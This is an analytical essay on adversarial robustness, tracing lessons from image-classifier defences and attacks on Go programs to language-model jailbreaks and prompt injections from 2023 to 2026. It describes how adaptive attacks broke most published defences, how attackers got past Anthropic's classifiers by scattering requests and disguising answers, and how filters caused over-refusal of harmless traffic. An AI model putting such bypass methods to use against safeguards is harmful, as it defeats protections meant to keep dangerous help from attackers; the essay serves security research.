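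The three re-tests described earlier covered ten detectors, nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and thirteen later defences. The attackers got past all the detectors, seven of the nine and all thirteen, which makes 30 of 32. Laplace's rule of succession turns such a count into a probability. It assumes that every defence has the same unknown chance of falling, and that before any tests all values of that chance were equally plausible. If k of n defences have fallen, the probability that the next one falls is

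(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 31 / 34, or about 91%.

This figure is probably too high, because the attackers chose many of their targets, and Tramèr and colleagues picked some of theirs out of suspicion. In the less selective sample from Athalye and colleagues, attacks broke seven of nine defences, so the rule gives 8/11, or 73%. With only nine cases, a 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from 49% to 91%. If the two certified defences left out of that sample are counted as unbroken, the estimate drops to 8/13, or 62%.

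The type of defence also matters. Both survivors in the ICLR sample used adversarial training, which was already known in 2018. The other seven were all broken, so the same sample gives an 8/9 (89%) chance that a defence based on some other idea, and without a proof, would be broken too.

In all three studies, "broken" means that the claimed robustness did not hold up, but some broken defences kept part of it. A stricter count of broken defences would exclude the two detectors that helped on simple data sets, the ICLR defence that the attackers only partly circumvented, and the three later defences that kept substantial accuracy. That leaves 24 of 32, for which the rule gives 74%.

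The rule also treats the 32 results as independent, although many of the defences shared a flaw and Carlini worked on all three studies. A reasonable forecast in 2023 would have been about an 80% chance that a skilled attacker with full knowledge of a new, unproven defence of the model itself would break it. The image record gave no comparable figure for a complete commercial service with filters and account bans, because none of the three studies tested one.

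### Superhuman play without robustness

Someone who doubted the prediction about scale could have argued that image classifiers were not good enough yet. If adversarial examples come from incompetence, they should disappear once a system understands its task better than people do. The board game Go offered a way to test this, because Go programs had been far stronger than the best human players for years. They also learn by playing against copies of themselves, so their training already includes an opponent trying to win.

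In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues described an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an adversary program by having it play thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights, and during a game it could only make legal moves.

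Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It needed 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

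When they repeated the attack against the patched program, they found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the team estimates is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

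The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a blind spot, and a Go expert on the team learned to do the same by studying the adversary's games. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win. The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs without further training, but in only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

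These results show that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that every capable system must have such a weakness. Wang and colleagues said that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Language models also learn mostly from human writing rather than from games against themselves, so they may have different blind spots.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training. Using a slightly different version of the same attack, it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it examined 100,000. Each gain in win rate took more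 compute than it had against the undefended program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the idea much more thoroughly. Nobody could have used their results in early 2023, but they test several of the predictions in a setting that should favour the defender. The rules limit what an attacker can do, and the defended program is far better than people at its task. The team tried three defences:

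- They attacked newer KataGo networks that had trained for longer on ring positions collected by hand.
- They ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
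|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-collected positions, December 2023 | New trick with "gifts" of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-collected positions, May 2024 | New version of the ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
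| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence lost to a newly trained adversary, which fits the prediction about adaptive attacks. The defences also failed to generalise. After nine rounds KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but another version of the ring attack still worked. People see these versions as minor variations that are about equally easy to handle. The gift attack was a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

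Attacking did become harder. The newly trained adversary rarely won when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, whereas the original ring attack had won nearly every game against the undefended program at that setting. But training an adversary still took far less compute than training a Go program. The gift adversary needed 6% of its victim's training compute, and the new adversary in the table needed less than 5%.

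Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and suggested that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defence, so faster ways of finding attacks would help defenders too.

Go offers little evidence on whether robustness reduces usefulness, because a move that cannot be exploited is also a good move. The defences therefore failed for some reason other than a conflict between the two. The team suspects self-play training, since a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never explore the positions it misjudges.

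### A text filter trained against people

Researchers had also tried adversarial training on text before ChatGPT. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, chose a simple task in which a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth without introducing any physical injury to a character. A second model, the filter, scores each proposed sentence and rejects those that seem to describe an injury. An adversarial example here is a sentence that introduces an injury but that the filter accepts.

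The team first trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled story extracts, then improved it in three rounds. Contractors wrote examples that fooled it, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and contractors rewrote further extracts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team retrained the filter on all the data collected so far.

After this adversarial training, the average time contractors needed to fool the filter rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The 44-minute average has a 95% interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but the improvement is clear. The remaining failures also involved more implied injuries and fewer direct ones.

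The project had aimed for much more than a doubling. The original goal, according to dmz (2022), writing for the team in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, was a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. The result is a clear early case of attacks becoming harder but not impossible.

The experiment is weaker support for the prediction about usefulness. On ordinary story extracts, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training, and raters judged the filtered stories to be about as good as unfiltered ones. Adversarial training itself therefore had no visible downside. But the team had set the filter to be very cautious, and it rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. This hardly matters for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions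 would be far less useful.

### How researchers drew the comparison in 2023

In March 2023, FAR.AI compared image classifiers, Go programs and language models. It wrote that, to the best of its knowledge, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task had withstood a well-resourced attack. It said defences had either been broken or had "not yet attracted concerted effort to break them". It used the Go results to argue against waiting for greater capability to solve the problem, and the Redwood project to argue that greater generality would not solve it either.

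In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether models trained to be harmless would stay harmless when someone searched for the worst possible input. They tested two automatic text attacks meant to make chat models produce toxic phrases. Against Vicuna, an openly available chat model with safety training, neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time.

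That could have meant either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak, and many inventors of image defences had mistaken weak attacks for robustness. To find out, the team built tests with known solutions. They searched large numbers of short token sequences until they found some that made GPT-2, an older model, produce a particular rare word. They then tested whether the attacks could find any sequence with the same effect. The better attack solved 11% of the tests, and only 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Since every test had a solution, the attacks were clearly too weak for their failure to show that a model was robust.

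Existing methods for attacking image classifiers also worked on chat models that accept pictures. Carlini and colleagues used projected gradient descent to adjust the pixels of an image until the model began its reply with a chosen harmful phrase. The attack succeeded every time on all the openly available models they tried. They conjectured that better text attacks would achieve similar control, because these results proved that some inputs to the network's inner layers produce harmful output.

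Not everyone heeded the warning. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey published in September 2023, cited the same paper as showing that aligned models can effectively counter a wide range of text attacks. Readers had often misread papers on image defences in the same way.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues were more doubtful about the comparison in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, also published in September 2023. They applied three standard types of image defence to language models and found that filtering and rewriting inputs worked much better than they had expected from experience with images. They argued that language models needed different threat models, and left open whether stronger text attacks would make results in the two fields similar again.

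### Why jailbreaks might be harder than image attacks

Image attacks follow the gradient in small steps, but a text attack has to replace one token with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will work. Jain and colleagues estimated that the leading automatic text attack took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. It used 513,000 model evaluations, while an image attack can succeed with a single gradient.

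An adaptive attack on a language model is harder still. Carlini and Wagner beat image detectors in 2017 by adding the detector's score to the attack's objective, but the text attacks of 2023 worked poorly when they had to optimise for two goals at once. A longer attack string does not necessarily help, because every added token enlarges the search space.

The same difficulty hurts defenders who use adversarial training, though. Ten gradient steps or fewer are enough to attack a training image, but one text attack could take hours on several processors, so developers would have to train on fewer and less varied attacks.

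This advantage also applies only to automatic search. Since ChatGPT's release, people had been jailbreaking it by writing ordinary sentences. And if a model accepts pictures, an attacker can go back to adjusting pixels.

Another difference is that a company can protect the whole service by hiding the weights, screening requests and answers with separate models, limiting the number of attempts and banning suspicious users. Jain and colleagues noted that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID already got much of their security from keeping their models secret. They regarded white-box robustness as only an aspiration for language models. If a model's weights are openly released, an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing and needs no jailbreak.

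Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, went further and advised most companies not to build robust models at all. They compared an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one that is less accurate by z. A share p of all inputs are attacks, which always fool the ordinary model and never add to the robust model's errors. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even at

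z = A · p.

For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, robustness is worth less than one point of accuracy. But the answer depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = k · A · p / (1 − p + k · p).

In the same example, robustness is worth about 9 points of accuracy when k is 10 and about 48 points when k is 100. The advice may suit a shop whose chatbot might insult someone, but it does not suit a company whose model could help build a weapon.

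Keeping a model secret also protects it less than it seems to, because attacks transfer between models. The Go expert, for example, could beat programs whose networks he had never inspected.

Finally, any wrong label counts as a success against an image classifier, but a jailbreak has to produce something useful, such as dangerous instructions that work. When Carlini and colleagues got a model to explain how to get away with murder, its advice was poor. They thought the model was not competent enough and that a better one might give more harmful advice, so this protection should weaken as models improve.

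### The attacker's freedom to write anything

Image researchers usually allowed attackers to make only tiny changes to a picture, and after nine years of work the best CIFAR-10 network still failed on a third of the attacked pictures. A person attacking a chatbot has no such limit. A jailbreak doesn't have to pass for an innocent message, so it can be a long story, a false claim about the user's job or a string of nonsense. Jain and colleagues noted that the only limit is the amount of text the model can read, which is usually too large to matter.

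Stealth matters more when the attacker is not the user. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that someone else's AI assistant will read. Even then, the attacker can choose from a vast range of wordings.

This freedom makes it harder to define what a defence should cover. Adversarial training and certificates for images both start from a defined set of allowed changes. Nobody can define the set of harmful requests in the same way, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. The closest image task was the contest with unrestricted pictures of birds and bicycles, where defenders had made far less progress than on CIFAR-10.

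The table shows how each difference should change the predictions.

| Difference | Makes more likely | Makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic search over text is expensive | Training misses new kinds of attack; attack costs rise first | New defences fall quickly |
| Providers can hide weights, filter and ban | Attack costs rise first | New defences fall, when they protect a whole service |
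| A model or filter can refuse | Robustness costs usefulness, through refusals of harmless requests | New defences fall |
| A jailbreak must yield a useful answer | Attack costs rise first | New defences fall, while models are weak |
| Attackers can write anything | New defences fall; training misses new kinds of attack; robustness costs usefulness | A defence suddenly stops all attacks |

The most uncertain adjustment is for how quickly new defences are broken. When search tools are weak, a defence might look sound for months or years because nobody can attack it properly. A forecaster should therefore have expected some impressive early results and given them little weight until skilled people had also tried to break the defences by hand.

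The differences between language models and image classifiers could make scale either more or less helpful to robustness. A more capable language model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, an ability with no equivalent in larger image classifiers. But it can also follow more complicated instructions, including an attacker's, and give more useful answers once fooled. The image record still suggested that robustness would improve slowly with scale, but a forecaster had less reason to trust it on this question than on whether defences would survive adaptive attacks.

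## How those implications held up in language models, 2023 to 2026

By early 2026 there was evidence on all five predictions. The ones about adaptive attacks and rising attack costs held up best, and the one about usefulness held up worst. The prediction about scale was right about model size but did not account for the benefit of letting a model reason for longer. Training against known attacks protected models from some new kinds of attack but not others. Most of the evidence comes from models in use by the end of 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these conclusions may not apply to newer ones.

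### What counts as a successful jailbreak

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, which a program can check. In the opinion paper *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure in language models. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful text, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer would be useless to a criminal. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. If a defender builds a filter that resembles the judge, the defence can get a near-perfect score simply because both miss the same harmful answers.

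Results are also hard to compare over time because companies update their commercial models without announcing it. Two teams that test "the same" model a month apart may be testing different systems.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to say what a chatbot must never write, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a chatbot only has to avoid producing certain content while a classifier has to label every picture correctly. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, with fewer casual attempts succeeding, but say that in the worst case most models still produce harmful answers for someone determined enough. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. This is a fair warning about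 worst-case security, but it leaves out the time and skill an attack requires, which researchers have since measured.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve recent language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using the kind of re-test that had broken many image defences. Some of the twelve add protective wording to the prompt, some train the model on example attacks, and some use a separate filter model. Two rely on a check that is meant to be kept secret from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually from tests against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search program.

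The new attackers adapted their methods to each defence and had plenty of computing power. They used gradient-based methods, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and a search program that kept and varied the most promising attempts. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

| Defence | Type | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
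|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt wording | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Secret check | 95% |
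| Data Sentinel | Secret check | Bypassed in every case |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The table's percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Keeping the MELON defense secret did little to protect it. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. An attacker who didn't know the method still succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing it raised the figure to 95%.

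The image record had suggested that a skilled, fully informed attacker had about an 80% chance of breaking a new, unproven defence. At that rate, the chance of breaking all twelve would be 0.8¹², or about 7%, if the results were independent, so the true rate may be higher. But Nasr and colleagues chose the defences to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and several share a design. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences, also took part. Even with these reservations, the first prediction held.

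Attacks on image classifiers were a poor guide to how attackers would break language models. Simple programs find better attacks on image classifiers than people can. But on a subset of the language-model tests where Nasr and colleagues could compare a search program with human contestants, the program succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. This also makes defense harder, because defenders cannot automatically generate training examples of attacks that only people can find.

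The study also tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much it would cost to break them. Its search program could see the filters' confidence scores, which an ordinary customer of a commercial service normally cannot.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Researchers at FAR.AI ran the first large public study of how language models' robustness changes with size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). They tested ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and several Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, so that a wrong label would clearly count as a successful attack. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text.

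Without safety training, the effect of model size depended on the task. When the Pythia models classified film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but they had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from each safety example.

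They then trained the classifiers against attacks, adding 200 new attacked examples in each round. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. To compare the two sides, the team measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. In outline,

A = k · Dˢ,

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's computation on adversarial training, and k and s are constants fitted for each model. On the spam task s was below 1 at every model size, which favours the attacker. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled their spending would raise the attacker's costs by only about 41%. However, larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it,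 though none of the models in the study had reached that point.

Later results also suggest that size alone does not make a model robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and reports that the larger ones take more computation to attack but are not equivalently more robust. Part of the extra computation is unavoidable, since every query to a larger model requires more. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in leading models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributed the improvements in safety to engineering effort.

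Developers have also increased the amount of computation models use to reason before answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of this on OpenAI's own o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage where an attacker could write anything to try to get a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate of the attacks fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted on web pages also stopped working in most settings. The team had not trained the models against these attacks.

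Earlier work on image classifiers gave little reason to expect this. An ordinary image classifier uses the same amount of computation on every picture. Randomized smoothing uses more, but the defender has to choose noise that suits a particular kind of change to the image. With longer reasoning, the defender didn't have to make such a choice, and it also improves a model's ordinary performance.

Longer reasoning helped much less with requests whose harmfulness was debatable. An automated attacker found a successful rewording within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model, because a reworded request for information with both good and bad uses may no longer break OpenAI's rules. That is plausible, but it also means the test gives no evidence that longer reasoning protects against such requests.

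The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed but did not stop the attackers. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Attackers could also try to make a model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

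Other researchers found that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the setting. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it also made smaller open models more robust, but that it consistently made models *less* robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains only for models that were already fairly robust, and suggests that extra reasoning would help more if models were trained on attacked data.

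The second prediction therefore held for model size. It was too pessimistic about longer reasoning where the rules are clear, but more accurate for the ambiguous requests that many jailbreaks exploit.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Howe and colleagues tested the third prediction by changing an attack slightly after training. They trained models against attacks that added a string of tokens to the end of a text, and the models also resisted a different, weaker attack in the same place. When the team moved the string to a point 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

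The three defences in the table that rely on example attacks also failed at least 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, which protected networks only against the weak attacks used in training.

The main evidence against the prediction comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that surround a language model. The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. It might permit school chemistry and forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and the developers produce more by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. One classifier trained on these examples checks the user's message, and another checks the model's answer as it is written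 and can stop it partway through.

The team tested a version of the filters for chemical weapons on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, some of them entirely new. The model with filters blocked 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model with only its own safety training. This protection was much broader than results from image classifiers had suggested. One likely reason is that a filter on answers can block recognisably harmful content without recognising the attacker's trick. But the set of attempts was fixed, so the test did not measure how well the filters would work against someone who kept adjusting to them.

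*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two families of attack that got past Anthropic's filters. One scatters a request through a longer text, and the other has the model disguise its answer so that it makes sense only alongside the question. The existing output filter checked answers without the question, so Anthropic introduced an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. The existing classifier for user messages could do this job without special training, but the developers had to see the attacks before they knew that the design needed changing.

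The third prediction was partly correct. Training on a wide range of examples can protect against many unseen variations, but it did not protect against every new family of attack.

### The cost to ordinary users

Anthropic's first red-teamed prototype seemed to confirm that robustness makes a model less useful. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content and adjusted the thresholds. The new version, which covered chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the resulting system wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic.

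By January 2026, filters flagged fewer queries and needed much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues tried their latest system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Their version of the older design, with separate filters for questions and answers, flagged 0.073%, so the new design apparently accounts for less than half of the improvement since 2025. The new design mainly saved computation, adding only 3.5% as much as the older filters did. If those filters still added about as much as in 2025, the latest ones add less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

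Most of that saving comes from checking in two stages. A "linear probe" first computes a weighted sum of signals that the language model has already produced while writing its answer. For one open model, the team estimates that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their two scores:

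z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

A suspicious score at the first stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

The fourth prediction mostly did not hold for defences of this kind. A filter for weapons questions leaves nearly all conversations alone, whereas adversarial training changes an image classifier's weights and can make it less accurate on any picture. The study by Howe and colleagues also contradicts the prediction, because accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training.

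The effect on harmless requests is small on average but larger for some people. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The trade-off also remains when harmful and harmless text look alike. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, many of the prompt injections that got past the filters looked like ordinary office instructions, and filters could not have caught them without many more false alarms.

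### What an attack costs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, provides the best outside evidence on the fifth prediction. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested, though finding one took longer for certain models and kinds of request. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release on the same work, states that the time needed rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Davies reports that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models.

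These gains were uneven. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with openly released weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers seem to have focused mostly on the requests they consider most dangerous, so the 40-fold figure does not apply to jailbreaks in general.

Anthropic's contests provide more detail, though the company was testing its own product. In the contest for the 2025 prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participants mostly exploited the marking scheme, for example by producing very long answers that picked up points, a measurement problem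 of the kind Rando and colleagues describe. The prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success did not show that a practical system could do the same.

Later contests used eight questions to test more usable systems. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

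| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that answered every question |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered every question |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

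The latest version had the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to support a firm conclusion. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest version's rate, which is better evidence of improvement. The comparison is still rough because Anthropic changed some of the questions and prizes between contests.

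Nobody in the contests found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage version. But expert testers outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A defence that survives a contest can therefore still fall to more skilled attackers, and the latest version may too.

Getting past the filters can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguising methods on Claude Opus 4, using difficult but harmless science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers may find methods that reduce accuracy less.

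Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial protection can matter a lot when a project has many steps. They assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all N steps is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. This probably overstates the protection, because the steps are unlikely to be independent. An attack that works on one question often works on similar ones. A partial answer may also be enough for someone with some training.

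The fifth prediction held, since attacks became much harder but remained possible. But the results from image classifiers were a poor guide to how much protection layered safeguards could add. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had beaten one image detector with changes only about 10% larger than before. A forecaster who relied on such results would have expected extra filters to hinder attackers only slightly. The time needed to jailbreak some language models rose about 40-fold, probably in large part because of such filters.

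The attacker's position explains much of the difference. Carlini and Wagner had the detector's gradient. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only whether it answers, and has to find wording that passes every filter and still produces useful advice. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters, but with far more feedback and computing power. The extra effort required is therefore partly due to the weakness of automated attacks on text, and it could fall quickly if they improve. Seven hours of expert work is still within reach of a determined attacker, and anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it.
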